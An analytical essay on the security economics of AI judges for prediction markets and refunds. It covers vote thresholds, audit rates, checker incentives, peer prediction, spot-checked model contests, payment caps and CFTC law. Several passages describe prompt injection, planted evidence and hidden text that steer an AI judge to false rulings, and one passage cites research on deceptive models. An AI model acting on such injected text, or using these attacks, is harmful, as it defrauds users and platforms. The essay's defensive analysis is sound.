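Gensyn has proposed a way to combine a model with a vote. Because the company runs Delphi, it has a commercial interest in showing that AI judges are safe. In its proposal, a language model gives the first answer, called the report. Anyone can dispute the report, and token holders can then overturn it if a large enough share of the votes, α, is against it. (In earlier sections, α was the share an attacker needs to control a vote. Here it is the share needed to overturn the report.)

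Let ε be the chance that the report is wrong. Suppose an attacker controls some of the votes and everybody else votes honestly. The attacker's task depends on whether the report is right:

- If the report is right, the attacker has to overturn it, which takes a share α of the votes.
- If the report is wrong, the attacker only has to stop the honest voters from overturning it. They need α, so the attacker needs just over 1 − α.

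Gensyn measures how easy each attack is by the share of votes the attacker doesn't need. That is 1 − α in the first case and α in the second. It multiplies each by the chance that the case arises and calls the larger result the system's vulnerability:

max{(1 − ε)(1 − α), εα}

Raising α makes a correct report harder to overturn, but it also makes a wrong report easier to protect. The first term falls as α rises and the second grows, so the maximum is smallest where they are equal:

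(1 − ε)(1 − α) = εα

If the model is wrong with probability ε, the best threshold is α = 1 − ε and the vulnerability is ε(1 − ε). For a model that is wrong 5% of the time, the best threshold is 95% and the vulnerability is 0.05 × 0.95 = 4.75%.

The derivation requires credible neutrality, meaning that the report doesn't depend on who has money on which side. If bettors could influence the report, the designer would have to allow for any error rate from 0 to 100%. The vulnerability would be 1 − α at one extreme and α at the other, so the best choice would be a threshold of one half, with a vulnerability of one half. Gensyn concludes that a simple majority is the best UMA can do with its present proposers, who can see the bets before they answer. (UMA in fact now requires 65%.)

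### How a high threshold helps small groups

The chance that an attack succeeds depends on how many votes the attacker has, and is not the same thing as the 4.75% vulnerability. The table shows this chance for a model that is wrong 5% of the time, still assuming that everyone else votes honestly.

| Attacker's share of the votes | Chance of a false outcome with a simple majority | Chance of a false outcome with a 95% threshold |
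|---|---|---|
| Less than 5% | 0% | 0% |
| 5% to 50% | 0% | 5% |
| 50% to 95% | 100% | 5% |
| More than 95% | 100% | 100% |

Gensyn's threshold is much better than a simple majority against someone with 60% of the votes, who could otherwise decide every dispute. But it is worse against someone with 25%, roughly the share that one holder cast in the minerals dispute. That person could protect every wrong report alone under Gensyn's rule, which they couldn't do under a simple majority. Both situations are realistic on UMA, where a few wallets hold much of the vote.

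A more accurate model makes this problem worse because the formula gives a higher threshold. If the model is wrong only 1% of the time, the threshold is 99%, and anyone with just over 1% of the votes can keep a wrong ruling in place. Honest voters may also fail to reach 99% because a few of them misread the question.

A designer who can estimate the largest likely bloc doesn't need such an extreme threshold. If no group will control more than 30% of the votes, any threshold from just above 30% to 70% stops both attacks. If a group might control 60%, no threshold can stop both. A threshold of 61% would still stop that group from overturning correct reports. The chance of a false outcome would be 5%, the same as with a 95% threshold, but groups with less than 39% of the votes could no longer protect a wrong report.

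### When the attacker causes the error

So far the attacker has had to wait for the model to make a mistake. An attacker who can cause the mistake gains much more from a high threshold. If planted evidence or a prompt injection is certain to produce a wrong report, ε is 1 for that question. With α still at 95%, the vulnerability becomes 95%, almost twice the 50% that Gensyn calculates for a system without credible neutrality.

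The attacker would then need few votes. In the earlier example, UMA has 20 million staked tokens, worth 51 cents each. An attacker who bought and staked just over 1.05 million more, for about $540,000, would have the 5% needed to protect a false report. Under a simple majority, the attacker would need to buy and stake 20 million, for about $10.2 million. In both cases the attacker could sell the tokens afterwards, so the actual cost would be lower.

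Credible neutrality doesn't rule out tampering with evidence. In Gensyn's formal definition, the report may depend on the true answer and on the state of the world, but not on the bets. The state of the world includes all evidence about the event, so if someone edits a map to win a bet, the false map becomes part of that state. A model that reads the map will give the same wrong answer regardless of who has bet on the outcome, so it still meets the definition.

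Gensyn treats resistance to false data as a separate requirement and leaves its full analysis for later. But the recommended threshold depends on that resistance, because it is calculated with a fixed ε. Until a platform knows how easily an attacker can raise ε, it can't safely set the threshold from the model's ordinary error rate.

UMA's existing agent wouldn't qualify as neutral even under the formal definition. According to UMA, part of the agent rejects an answer if Polymarket's prices imply at least 85% confidence in the opposite outcome. This can catch faulty data, since traders often know the result, but someone could also buy enough shares in the false outcome to make the agent reject the true one. After four failed attempts, the agent marks the question "Too Early" and waits, so the attack would delay the ruling rather than produce a false one.

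### Adjusting the threshold to the model's confidence

Gensyn also suggests setting a separate threshold for each question. If the model estimates that it has a 2% chance of being wrong, overturning its ruling would take 98% of the votes. This works only if bettors can't influence the estimates and the estimates are calibrated, meaning that the model is wrong in 2% of such cases.

Kota's results show what this could look like. The table applies Gensyn's formula to the error rates of Kota's panel.

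| Panel's answer | Error rate | Votes needed to overturn it | Votes needed to protect it if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous, high confidence | 2.1% | 97.9% | Just over 2.1% |
| Unanimous, lower confidence | 24.6% | 75.4% | Just over 24.6% |
| Split | 42.2% | 57.8% | Just over 42.2% |

This is sensible when nobody interferes, because voters get more power where the models are less reliable. But it gives an attacker a reason to plant convincing evidence. If that evidence turns a split panel into a confident, unanimous one, the attacker needs about 2% of the votes instead of 42% to protect the false answer.

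Another refinement applies to questions with several possible answers. An attacker who has bet on one particular wrong answer benefits only from mistakes that favour it. Let ε* be the chance of such a mistake. The best threshold becomes

(1 − ε) / (1 − ε + ε*)

If six candidates are running and the model's 5% of errors are spread evenly over the five wrong answers, ε* is 1%. The best threshold is then about 99%, and the vulnerability drops from 4.75% to about 1%.

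Language models' errors probably cluster on the same wrong answers rather than spreading evenly. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. Gensyn acknowledges that models have predictable biases and recommends testing them on past questions. The refinement also doesn't help with Yes-or-No contracts, because they have only one wrong answer.

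### The missing sum of money

Gensyn's formula leaves out how much money depends on the answer, so it can't show whether an attack pays.

The stake rule from Liu and colleagues calculates the required stake by dividing the gain from manipulation by the share of votes an attacker needs. For a gain of $1 million, it requires $2 million of stake under a simple majority. With Gensyn's 95% threshold, if the report is right, the attacker must commit 95% of the votes, so the market needs only about $1.05 million. If the report is wrong, the attacker needs just over 5%, so the market needs $20 million.

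A platform that switched to a 95% threshold and kept its $2 million of stake would therefore be less secure against anyone who could fool the model. That person could protect a false ruling worth $1 million by risking slightly more than $100,000.

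## How can people be paid to check rulings honestly?

A stake deters cheats only if somebody checks the ruling and reports it if it is false. Checking takes time, and someone who skips it may earn more than someone who does it properly. A payment scheme is incentive-compatible when each participant does best by checking carefully and reporting honestly, as long as the others do the same.

### Why checking doesn't pay when fraud is rare

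In a bonded challenge, as on Polymarket, anyone can dispute a claim by posting a bond, and the winner takes some or all of the loser's bond. This costs little to run because unchallenged claims need no review.

But challengers earn money only from false claims, and to find those they have to check true ones too. Suppose a check costs $20 and catching a false claim earns $400. If a fraction f of claims are false, the average check earns f × $400, so checkers break even when

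f = $20 / $400 = 5%

If fewer than 5% of claims are false, checkers lose money and stop. Cheats then face less risk, and fraud increases until checking pays again. So fraud tends to settle around 5% and doesn't disappear. A heavier penalty for cheats doesn't change that figure unless checkers receive some of the penalty, because the figure depends only on what checkers spend and earn. Competition between checkers raises the break-even rate. If two people check every claim and each has an even chance of reporting a false one first, they break even when 10% of claims are false.

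A successful challenger on Polymarket earns $375. The first proposal matched the final settlement at least 99.8% of the time in late 2025, so someone who checked every proposal would have earned at most about 75 cents per check. A professional checker would have to automate the work or look only at suspicious proposals.

Traders fill much of this gap, because someone with $10,000 of Yes shares will check a proposal of No whatever the reward. Relying on traders works less well when hundreds of people stand to lose $20 each. In a refund system, no outsider loses money from a false approval, so the shop itself has to pay for the checking.

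Challengers also have to guess how the voters will rule. A Polymarket challenger gains $375 by winning and loses $750 by losing, so a challenge pays only if the chance of winning is above two-thirds. Someone who knew that Ukraine hadn't signed a minerals deal, but expected the voters to say it had, would have lost money on average by challenging.

Giving challengers the whole losing bond would improve those odds, but it would also help cheats. Someone who had made a false claim and feared discovery could challenge it from a second account and get all the money back. If the winner receives only half, the cheat still loses $375.

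### How often to audit

A platform can avoid the problem of rare fraud by paying auditors for every check, whatever they find. It then has to decide how many claims to check. Let a be the chance of an audit. A false claim gains π if nobody audits it. If somebody does, the platform takes back π and imposes a further loss, D. On average, a cheat earns

(1 − a) × π − a × D

This is zero or less when

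a ≥ π / (π + D)

which is Becker and Stigler's condition, solved for the chance of detection instead of the penalty. If a false claim gains $100,000 and D is $25,000, the platform has to audit 80% of claims. If D is $900,000, auditing 10% is enough. At $500 per audit, that reduces the cost from $400 per claim to $50.

If the platform can't get the money back, as with most crypto payments, the expected penalty alone must at least equal the gain, so the audit rate a must be at least π / D. With a $900,000 penalty, that is about 11%. With a $25,000 penalty, no amount of auditing deters cheating, because a cheat who is caught every time still keeps $75,000.

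Auditors also make mistakes. If they miss a quarter of the false claims they examine, the 10% audit rate has to rise to about 13%, and the 80% rate would have to rise to 107%, which is impossible.

Auditors can wrongly reject honest claims, which limits how large the penalty can be. Suppose they reject 1% of the honest claims they examine, and those claimants lose both the payment and the penalty. One honest claimant in 125 loses $125,000 with the small penalty, while one in 1,000 loses $1 million with the large one. The average loss is $1,000 in both cases, but most people would be much more afraid of losing $1 million and might never make a claim.

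The economics of auditing goes back to Townsend's *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (1979), which considers a borrower who knows how much a business has earned and a lender who can find out only by paying for an inspection. If the lender can't inspect at random, the best contract is ordinary debt, in which the borrower pays a fixed sum and the lender inspects only when the borrower claims to be unable to pay. A refund system can save money in the same way by checking only claims for money.

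Townsend noted that random inspections can be even cheaper. Mookherjee and Png's *Optimal Auditing, Insurance, and Redistribution* (1989) showed that random audits are generally best when people dislike risk, and that people who pass an audit should get a reward. For example, a shop could give a small credit to customers whose claims it has checked and confirmed. The credit makes honesty more attractive relative to cheating, without raising the penalty.

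These results assume that the platform will keep its promise to audit. Audits that deter fraud find hardly any, so they look like a waste of money. A manager who cuts them will see no harm until cheats notice. If the platform used a public random number to choose which claims to audit and published the results, outsiders could see whether the audits were still happening.

An auditor who earns $20 for each check can approve everything without looking. The platform can guard against this by planting claims that it knows are false. Suppose one claim in twenty is planted and an auditor loses $400 for missing one. Skipping a check then saves the auditor $20 worth of work but loses $20 on average in penalties, so planting claims at any higher rate makes the work worth doing. Teutsch and Reitwießner proposed something similar in 2017 for Truebit, a system that pays people to check computations,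 and called the planted mistakes forced errors. Planting is easier in a queue of refund claims than in a prediction market, where a false proposal could alarm traders.

### Paying voters to read the evidence

Voters also need a reason to check. Reading the evidence takes a small voter as long as a large one, but UMA's penalty for missing a vote depends on the size of the stake. Someone with 1,000 tokens staked loses one token by missing a vote, about 51 cents at May 2026 prices, which isn't much for even five minutes' work.

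Liu and colleagues compare two ways of paying voters. A platform can pay a fixed rate for each dollar of stake, or it can set aside a fixed pool for each market and divide it in proportion to stake. Suppose every voter has $100,000 staked and spends $4 on checking. A rate of $4 per $100,000 costs the platform $40 if ten people vote and $400 if a hundred do. A $40 pool costs the same however many people vote, and it gives ten voters $4 each. If an eleventh joins, each share drops to $3.64, which no longer covers the cost of checking, so somebody has a reason to leave.

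The researchers prefer the pool because it caps spending in advance. They also prove that in a single market a pool can attract the same voters as any fixed rate for the same total payment, but replacing a pool with a fixed rate may cost more.

To find the pool size needed, they list voters by their checking cost per dollar of stake, lowest first, and add each one whose share would cover the cost. Suppose a market needs $1.5 million of stake. Alice has $1 million, Bob has $600,000 and Carol has $100,000, and each would spend $4 on checking. A pool of $10.67 pays Alice $6.67 and Bob $4. Carol would get only 63 cents, so she stays out, but the market already has the stake it needs. With any smaller pool, Bob would stay out too.

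The simulation applied this method to the challenged Polymarket markets that UMA's voters had enough stake to secure. Voting records don't show what a check costs, so Liu and colleagues tried average costs of 20 cents for a check with AI help, $1 for about five minutes of human work and $4 for about twenty minutes. They simulated each market 1,000 times with costs that varied between voters.

They also grouped the markets into 401 batches, with the markets in each batch voted on together. The method for batches is more cautious. It picks the largest voters until their combined stake covers every market, then pays enough for them to take part even if everyone else joins and takes a share of the pool. The table shows the reward that would have been enough for a given share of markets or batches.

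| Average cost of a check | 99% of single markets | Half of batches | 95% of batches | 99% of batches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.20 | About $20 | $3 | $22 | $200 |
| $1 | About $120 | $13 | $109 | $1,002 |
| $4 | About $480 | $51 | $435 | $4,009 |

Liu and colleagues point out that a single forfeited $750 bond would pay for 99% of single markets even at the highest cost. But Polymarket already gives half of that bond to the winner of the dispute, leaving $375. That would still pay for 99% of single markets at the two lower costs, but not at the highest, which requires $480.

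### Why real voters might want more

The rewards are this low partly because one or two large voters can often supply all the stake a market needs. Those voters can then settle the market however they like, and only the threat of losing their stake keeps them honest.

The model also assumes that anyone who pays for a check learns the correct answer, but real voters misread rules. Alice profits $2.67 from her vote and has $1 million at risk. If she and Bob made an honest mistake and the reviewer took her stake, she would lose the profit from 375,000 votes. She would want a much larger reward, or a reviewer who could tell mistakes from fraud.

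The model also leaves out voters who don't check at all. About 54% of the UMA votes that Liu and colleagues collected ended in "Too early", so someone who always gave that answer would have been right more than half the time. The risk of losing a stake discourages this, but a voter might still save time by copying a language model's answer. If the few large voters all use the same language model, one piece of hidden text could mislead them all.

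The rewards also don't account for the cost of locking up money. A market where someone could gain $1 million from a false ruling needs about $1.54 million of stake at UMA's threshold. At 10% a year, locking that up for the 48 hours after settlement costs about $840, which in nearly every market is more than the reward for checking. Voters may not mind if they would have kept the money staked anyway.

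### Who reports a false result?

Liu and colleagues assume that someone appeals every manipulated result and that the reviewer is always right, but they don't model what an appeal costs or earns. The problem of paying challengers therefore recurs at the appeal stage.

Traders who have lost a lot of money have a good reason to appeal, because the reviewer can compensate them from the cheats' stakes. But if 200 people each lose $50 to a false ruling, they may all wait for someone else to post the bond. If people appealed 90% of manipulated results and the reviewer got 90% of those right, cheats would lose their stake only 81% of the time. The stake needed to protect $1 million would then rise from $1.54 million to $1.9 million.

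Compensation can also encourage appeals against true results. Suppose traders on the losing side could share $1 million if the reviewer wrongly punished honest voters, and the reviewer makes that mistake 1% of the time. An appeal would be worth $10,000 on average, so a bond of a few hundred dollars wouldn't discourage it. The bond has to be small enough for honest traders to afford but large enough to make this gamble unattractive, and if the reviewer is fallible, there may be no amount that does both.

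### When nobody will ever know the answer

Audits and appeals need a reviewer who can find the truth. For some questions, such as whether a grant application deserved funding, there may never be proof of the right answer. Peer prediction handles such questions by paying people according to how well their reports predict what others report.

Paying reviewers for agreeing with each other can reward lying. Suppose 90% of applications are good and each reviewer forms the right impression 80% of the time. Two reviewers read the same application and earn $10 each if they agree. If one thinks it is bad, there is still a 62% chance that the other thinks it is good, because most applications are. The first reviewer would then earn $6.15 on average by saying "good" and only $3.85 by honestly saying "bad".

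Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2005), in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, avoid this by turning each report into a forecast. In this example, someone who likes an application should expect the other reviewer to like it 78% of the time, compared with 62% for someone who doesn't. The platform works out these percentages and pays

$10 × (1 − (outcome − forecast)²)

where the outcome is 1 if the other reviewer says "good" and 0 if they say "bad". A reviewer with a bad impression now earns $7.63 on average by telling the truth and $7.35 by lying. One with a good impression earns $8.31 for the truth and $8.02 for a lie. Honesty pays best in both cases, even though nobody ever finds out whether the application was good.

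However, an honest reader earns only $8.13 on average, while someone who says "good" every time without reading anything earns $8.06. If checking costs a reviewer $1, the platform would have to make the payments about 14 times as large to make it worthwhile. It could then charge everyone a fixed fee to recover most of the money, but some honest reviewers would end up owing more than they had earned.

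Collusion is a bigger problem, because if both reviewers agree to say "good" every time, each earns $9.53 without having to read anything. *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency* (Dasgupta and Ghosh, 2013) makes this unprofitable by using several questions. Its method rewards two reviewers for agreeing on the same question and subtracts how often their answers match on different questions. Reviewers who always say "good" match every time in both comparisons, so the subtraction leaves them with nothing.

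A group can still cheat by agreeing to say "good" whenever the applicant's name begins with A to M. If that covers half the applicants, their answers always match on the same applicant but only half the time on different applicants, so they earn as much as excellent reviewers would. The method rewards reviewers for using any information they have in common, whether or not it is relevant to the question.

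Language models have made peer prediction usable for written reports as well as ratings. In *Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2024), a language model estimates how well one person's review predicts another's. On reviews of papers submitted to a machine-learning conference, human reviews scored highest on average, followed by GPT-4's and then GPT-3.5's.

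*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) applies the idea to the models themselves, rewarding a model when its answers help predict other models' answers, without a list of correct ones. This restored most of the truthfulness that an 8-billion-parameter model had lost through malicious training, even though the model that calculated the rewards was about sixty times smaller. A small model that judged answers directly did worse than chance against deceptive models 5 to 20 times its size.

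These results are encouraging for a platform that can't afford a judge as capable as the models it checks. But models often make the same mistakes, and peer prediction may reward them for it. An attacker who shows every model the same false article also gives them shared information, much like the rule about applicants' names.

### Competing models and a human jury

People can also check many subjective rulings by judging a few of them and using their judgments to choose between AI systems. Vitalik Buterin has called it a "bad idea" to let an AI hand out funding, because applicants would fill their submissions with instructions to pay them. According to CryptoSlate's *Ethereum founder Vitalik Buterin calls ‘AI governance’ a “bad idea”*, he would prefer an open market where anyone can contribute a model and anyone can demand a spot check by a human jury.

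*Distilled Human Judgment Reifying AI Alignment*, an essay by the Ethereum Foundation employee who leads its work on this, compares the idea to a teacher who has 1,000 assignments but grades only 100. Several models grade all 1,000, and the model that best matches the teacher's grades sets the other 900. Since the models' builders don't know which 100 the teacher has graded, they need models that do well on all 1,000.

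Because the audit rule checks one assignment in ten, the penalty for getting caught has to be at least nine times the gain from a false grade to deter cheating. If someone could earn $2,000 by having their model overrate a friend's project, the penalty would have to be at least $18,000. But a single bad grade among 100 hardly changes a model's average score, so the actual penalty may be close to zero. Auditing a sample is therefore a good way to find models that are generally inaccurate, but a poor way to find one that cheats on a single project.

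### How the trial went

Deep Funding is a trial of this idea. It divides money among open-source software projects that Ethereum depends on. Jurors compare two projects at a time and say which is more valuable and by what factor. Models propose what share of the money each project should get.

In the first full run, in late 2025, jurors made about 700 comparisons between 45 projects. According to the organisers' *Deep Funding GG24 Web3 Tooling and Infra Round*, 30 models entered a contest to match the jury, and the winner's figures decided who got the money. People could also bet on the jury's verdict in a prediction market. Of ten model builders who received money to trade with, five made a profit and three made a small loss. The organisers put about $44,000 into the market so that others could trade, and got back about $38,000. They consider the $6,000 loss the price of the information,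 but it also helped pay the traders' profits, so those profits are weak evidence that the models were good.

The jury itself was unreliable. In *Model Submissions for Ethereum Deep Funding*, David Gasquez, a contestant, analysed 407 of the comparisons and found that 78.5% of the pairs had been seen by only one juror. Removing one juror's 17 comparisons changed the projects' shares by an average of 34%, while removing any other juror's changed them by no more than about 5%. Someone who wanted to redirect the money would have needed to win over only that one juror.

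Allan Niemerg, who later rebuilt the jurors' website, found in *Lessons from Building Verdict* that jurors disagreed 40% of the time about which of two projects was more valuable. They also exaggerated the differences. The typical juror said one project was worth five times as much as the other, but the values that best fit all the comparisons implied a ratio of 1.8. One juror rated the programming language Solidity 999 times as valuable as another tool, which gave Solidity about a quarter of all the funding.

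In the next round, which has $350,000 to distribute, market prices decide each project's share. *Deep Funding*, by Yeung, Lesaege and Mehta, explains how checking a few prices can keep traders honest about the rest. Some bets on a project pay out only if the jury examines it. Traders don't know which projects the jury will choose, so they should price each one as if it will be examined. Anyone who thinks a price is wrong can also pay for a jury evaluation, though Yeung, Lesaege and Mehta expect the threat alone to prevent most manipulation.

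This works best if the jury chooses which projects to compare at random. On Niemerg's website, jurors pick the three projects they consider most valuable, and can swap out the other projects they are offered or skip any comparison. Traders can therefore guess that the jury will look at famous projects and neglect obscure ones.

The market was also very small for the money it controlled. When the organisers published their update, traders had traded only $1,500, so the shares probably still reflected the AI model that had set the starting prices. A project that raised its own share from 1% to 3% would receive an extra $7,000. The organisers argue that other traders would profit by betting against an inflated price, which is true if they have enough time and money. Gasquez warns in a later note, *Deep Funding*, that a project might push up its price at the last minute. Averaging the price over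 several days would make that harder, as it did for Polymarket's Bitcoin contracts.

The organisers pay successful traders and model builders but not jurors, who were the hardest to find. Although Buterin reposted the launch of the new website, only about 20 people completed the whole process. Niemerg concludes that motivation matters more than the website's design. He suggests requiring each project to supply a juror before it can receive money. This would bring in people who know the software, but they would all be judging competitors for the same $350,000.

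To make the work easier, the website shows jurors an AI model's suggested answer. It also fills in figures for the software that a project relies on and asks the project's developers to correct them. Niemerg says they typically change four to seven entries. One contestant, Anas, guessed in *Model Submissions GG24 Deep Funding* that most jurors would edit only a few values, and he based his submission mainly on the suggested figures. When jurors change little, a model can score well by predicting another model's suggestions, and the human check becomes less independent.

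Contestants could also see some of the answers. The public ranking for this part of the contest depended on only 3 of 83 projects, and the organisers released the jury's figures for those three about a week before the end. Anas copied them into his entry. Ash, another contestant, used them to find his model's mistakes and rewrote its instructions for those three projects. His error fell from 0.36 to 0.075, but that is little evidence of how well his model did on the other 80. In another part of the contest, the organisers kept some of the jury's answers secret for the final scoring, according to an entry in *Model Submissions GG24 Deep Funding*.

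## What limits the loss when a corrupt ruling gets through?

Audits and stakes discourage false rulings but don't prevent all of them. A platform can also limit what a false ruling pays by putting ordinary software or a person between the model's decision and the money. In the earlier security condition, s × π ≤ F + d × S, most of these controls reduce either the attacker's gain, π, or the chance of collecting it, s.

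Transfer limits work only if the model can't waive them. CryptoSlate recommends that code outside the model check the recipient, amount and timing of every transfer, and stop the transfer or ask a person if anything breaks the rules. If that code blocks anything above $500, someone who gets the model to approve $50,000 receives nothing.

| Control | Effect on the attacker | Cost to honest users |
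|---|---|---|
| Cap per payment | Lowers the gain from each ruling | Larger valid claims need another route |
| Cap per day | Lowers the total gain before detection | Valid claims wait on busy days |
| Approved recipients | Lowers the gain, or raises the cost if the attacker has to get onto the list | New recipients have to register first |
| Delay before payment | Lowers the chance of collecting, if somebody notices the fraud in time | Everyone waits |
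| Human approval above a set sum | Lowers the chance of collecting a large payment | Slower decisions and higher staff costs |
| Reversible transfers | Lowers the gain that the attacker keeps | Recipients can't be sure the money is theirs |
| Reserve for compensation | None, unless the attacker can claim from it | Higher fees or prices |

A list of approved recipients suits a company that pays the same suppliers every month. A shop can similarly send refunds only to the card used for the purchase, and never for more than the purchase price. A fraudster then has to buy something first and can gain no more than its price. A prediction market can't list its winners in advance, but it can cap the open interest in each market and the total across all markets that one model settles.

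A reserve protects victims but doesn't deter attackers, and it can become a new target for theft. If a platform repays anyone whose AI agent sends money to a thief, an owner could trick their own agent into paying a second account they control, then claim repayment from the reserve.

### The $300,000 behind a $500 cap

Suppose an AI judge can approve refunds of up to $500, makes at most 200 rulings a day, and would pay false claims for three days before anyone noticed. An attacker with a reusable message could take

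$500 × 200 × 3 = $300,000

If the message costs $5,000 to find and the attacker can use it 600 times at the $500 cap, the profit is $295,000. Comparing the $5,000 with a single $500 payout makes the judge look safe because it ignores this reuse. The table shows how the maximum loss changes with a lower daily limit or faster detection.

| Limit on total payments per day | Detection after three days | Detection after one day |
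|---|---|---|
| $100,000 (200 payments of $500) | $300,000 | $100,000 |
| $15,000 | $45,000 | $15,000 |
| $5,000 | $15,000 | $5,000 |

Only the last combination makes a $5,000 attack unprofitable. If the shop normally receives 150 honest claims a day, averaging $80 each, it owes $12,000 a day. A daily limit of $15,000 would rarely delay an honest claim, but a limit of $5,000 would delay more than half of that money. An attacker could also use up a low limit with false claims, making honest customers wait even longer.

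The loss also depends on how the software counts a day. If the limit resets at midnight, an attacker who starts just before midnight can use four daily limits within 72 hours and take $400,000. Counting payments over the previous 24 hours prevents this. Detecting fraud within an hour helps much less if the attacker can submit all 200 claims in the first ten minutes, so a shop that relies on fast detection also needs an hourly limit.

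Three days is only a guess at how long an attack would last. Staff might quickly notice 200 false claims a day but overlook a single one. An attacker who took $500 a day for a year would collect $182,500, more than someone who took the full $100,000 and got caught after a day. Daily limits do little against this slower attack. Random audits and a yearly limit per customer do more, although the yearly limit works only if customers can't easily open new accounts.

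### Buying time to notice

A delay can protect more money than a cap without turning away any valid claims. If the shop holds every payment for two days and detects the attack after three, only the first day's payments have left, so the maximum loss falls from $300,000 to $100,000. With a three-day delay, it falls to zero. In general, the maximum loss is

daily limit × (days to detection − days of delay)

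or zero if the delay is at least as long as the time to detection.

This assumes that somebody examines the approved claims and can detect the fraud before the shop pays. If staff discover false claims only when they compare refunds with bank statements, delaying the payments also delays the discovery, and the shop saves nothing. The shop could shorten the wait for honest users by delaying only large refunds and refunds to new customers, but attackers would then use old accounts and make small claims.

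Human approval has a similar weakness. Suppose an employee must approve every refund of $200 or more. Even if the employee catches every false claim they review, an attacker who always asks for $199 can still take 200 × $199 × 3 = $119,400, though this is much less than $300,000. If a fifth of the 200 daily claims need approval and each takes ten minutes to review, the employee spends almost seven hours a day on them.

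The employee also needs evidence that the model didn't have, such as the seller's own photograph of the packed item, or they may approve the same fake.

If payments are reversible, money can be recovered even when a mistake is discovered later. If a bank can recover 40% of stolen payments, the attacker keeps $180,000 of the $300,000. Blockchain transfers are usually final, so recovery after the Grok theft depended on the attacker agreeing to return the tokens. Even with an ordinary bank, there may be little to recover if the attacker quickly withdraws the money or spends it on gift cards.

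### What US law asks of an exchange

Law can reduce losses by stopping an exchange from offering contracts that are too easy to corrupt. In the United States, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) regulates exchanges that offer event contracts, its name for bets on future events. Registered exchanges may list only contracts that are "not readily susceptible to manipulation".

The exchange decides whether a contract meets that standard. Until 2000, exchanges needed the regulator's approval to list a contract. Now an exchange can certify that a contract complies and start trading it the next business day, as the CFTC's *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026) explains. The regulator can later suspend the listing while it investigates a false certification or seeks to change the contract's terms, and it can also take the exchange to court.

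On 12 March 2026, CFTC staff published an advisory on how this duty applies to event contracts. According to Morrison Foerster's *CFTC Issues Notable Prediction Markets Advisory and Advance Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026), staff told exchanges to name the specific data sources that will settle a contract and assess how well those sources resist manipulation. Staff also warned about contracts whose outcome one person or a small group can decide, such as a bet on a referee's call. The law firm ZwillGen says staff strongly encourage exchanges to settle contracts using official reports or league data instead of a consensus among sources chosen later.

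This advice is hard to follow when a language model searches the web for its own evidence, because nobody can assess the sources before the model picks them. It is easier to follow when the model reads a fixed list of official pages, but the exchange would presumably also have to show that nobody could take control of the model through text on those pages.

The advisory restates existing duties, so its effect depends on whether the CFTC enforces them. Exchanges listed about five event contracts a year between 2006 and 2020 and about 1,600 in 2025, according to Morrison Foerster. In *The CFTC Is Tying Its Own Hands on Prediction Markets*, Shaw (2026) argues that the agency has lost staff while the industry has grown, and that a rule it proposed in June would treat a listing as approved if the agency failed to review it.

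Under that proposal, the CFTC would also consider the risk of manipulation, and whether settlement criteria are clear and publicly verifiable, when deciding whether to ban a contract as contrary to the public interest. But this review would apply only to contracts involving crime, terrorism, assassination, war, gaming or similar activities. The CFTC would also be less inclined to ban a contract if a ban seemed likely to push trading to foreign platforms with less supervision. This is a reasonable concern, since the duty to list only manipulation-resistant contracts applies to registered exchanges. But it gives popular contracts some protection from a ban, because they are the most likely to move abroad.

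### When punishment deters

Legal punishment adds to the cost of corruption as a stake does, and the earlier rule for audits also applies. Someone who would have to repay the gain and pay a penalty if caught has no financial reason to corrupt a ruling when the chance of getting caught is at least the gain divided by the sum of the gain and the penalty.

The CFTC's first manipulation case in a prediction market shows how much the size of the penalty matters. Former congressman George Santos bet on whether he would attend the 2026 State of the Union address. His misleading posts about his plans moved the price, and he switched sides of the bet between posts. In July 2026 he agreed to repay about $17,500 in profits, pay a $17,500 penalty and stop trading on registered exchanges for three years, according to Akin's *CFTC Targets George Santos for Manipulative Trading* (2026).

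With a penalty equal to the gain, this manipulation was worth trying unless the chance of getting caught was at least 50%. NPR's *Kalshi bans former congressman George Santos for life* reports that Kalshi, where Santos made the trades, also fined him $71,356 and banned him for life. If he pays both penalties, that threshold falls to about 16%. The U.S. Code's *Enjoining or restraining violations* lets a court impose a penalty of up to $1 million or three times the gain, whichever is larger. A $1 million penalty would have deterred a $17,500 fraud even if the chance of getting caught was 2%.

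The law is weaker against larger frauds. Once the gain passes about $333,000, the maximum penalty is three times the gain, so a civil case deters only people who expect at least a 25% chance of getting caught. Prison matters more at that scale, and the U.S. Code allows up to ten years for criminal violations.

Santos was easy to identify because a registered exchange has records of who its customers are. The 821 wallets that profited from Polymarket's Bitcoin contracts made an average of about $10,000 each. A 1% chance of a $1 million penalty would have deterred a typical owner, but the researchers could see only the wallets, not their owners. The change to average prices ended the profits. A wallet doesn't guarantee anonymity, though. A US Army sergeant is fighting criminal charges over alleged Polymarket bets on the capture of Nicolás Maduro, according to Law360's *CFTC Weighs In On Criminal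 Case Over Soldier's Maduro Bet*.

Even when prosecutors know who the attacker is, they must bring the case in the right court. In the Mango Markets case, the judge found that the trial didn't belong in New York. Venable's *Venue Fatal in Crypto Fraud Case* (2025) explains that a vendor's staff in Manhattan had helped identify the manipulation and an investor elsewhere in the state had tried to withdraw funds, but neither was an essential part of the crime. An attacker abroad may be even harder to punish, because prosecutors also need another country to extradite the suspect. A platform that accepts anonymous users from anywhere should therefore treat legal penalties as close to zero when it sets its limits.

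Some ways of profiting from a bad judge may be legal. The CFTC's main anti-fraud rule forbids deception, but it doesn't generally require traders to disclose what they know (Levin, Deegan and colleagues, 2026, *Prediction Markets and Market Misconduct*). Planting hidden text to mislead a model is probably fraud. But a trader who tests a copy of the model, finds a question it will get wrong and bets on the wrong answer may not be committing fraud, because they haven't deceived anyone or broken a duty of confidence.

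A platform can fill part of that gap with its own rules. Kalshi forbids anyone with even slight influence over an event from trading on it. An equivalent rule for settlement would bar the person who writes an AI judge's prompt from betting on its ruling. Written terms may also help in court. Law360 (2025) notes that what a platform's code allows can affect whether conduct counts as fraud, so a platform that relies on code alone may find it harder to show that an attacker broke a rule.

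### Who pays when the judge is wrong?

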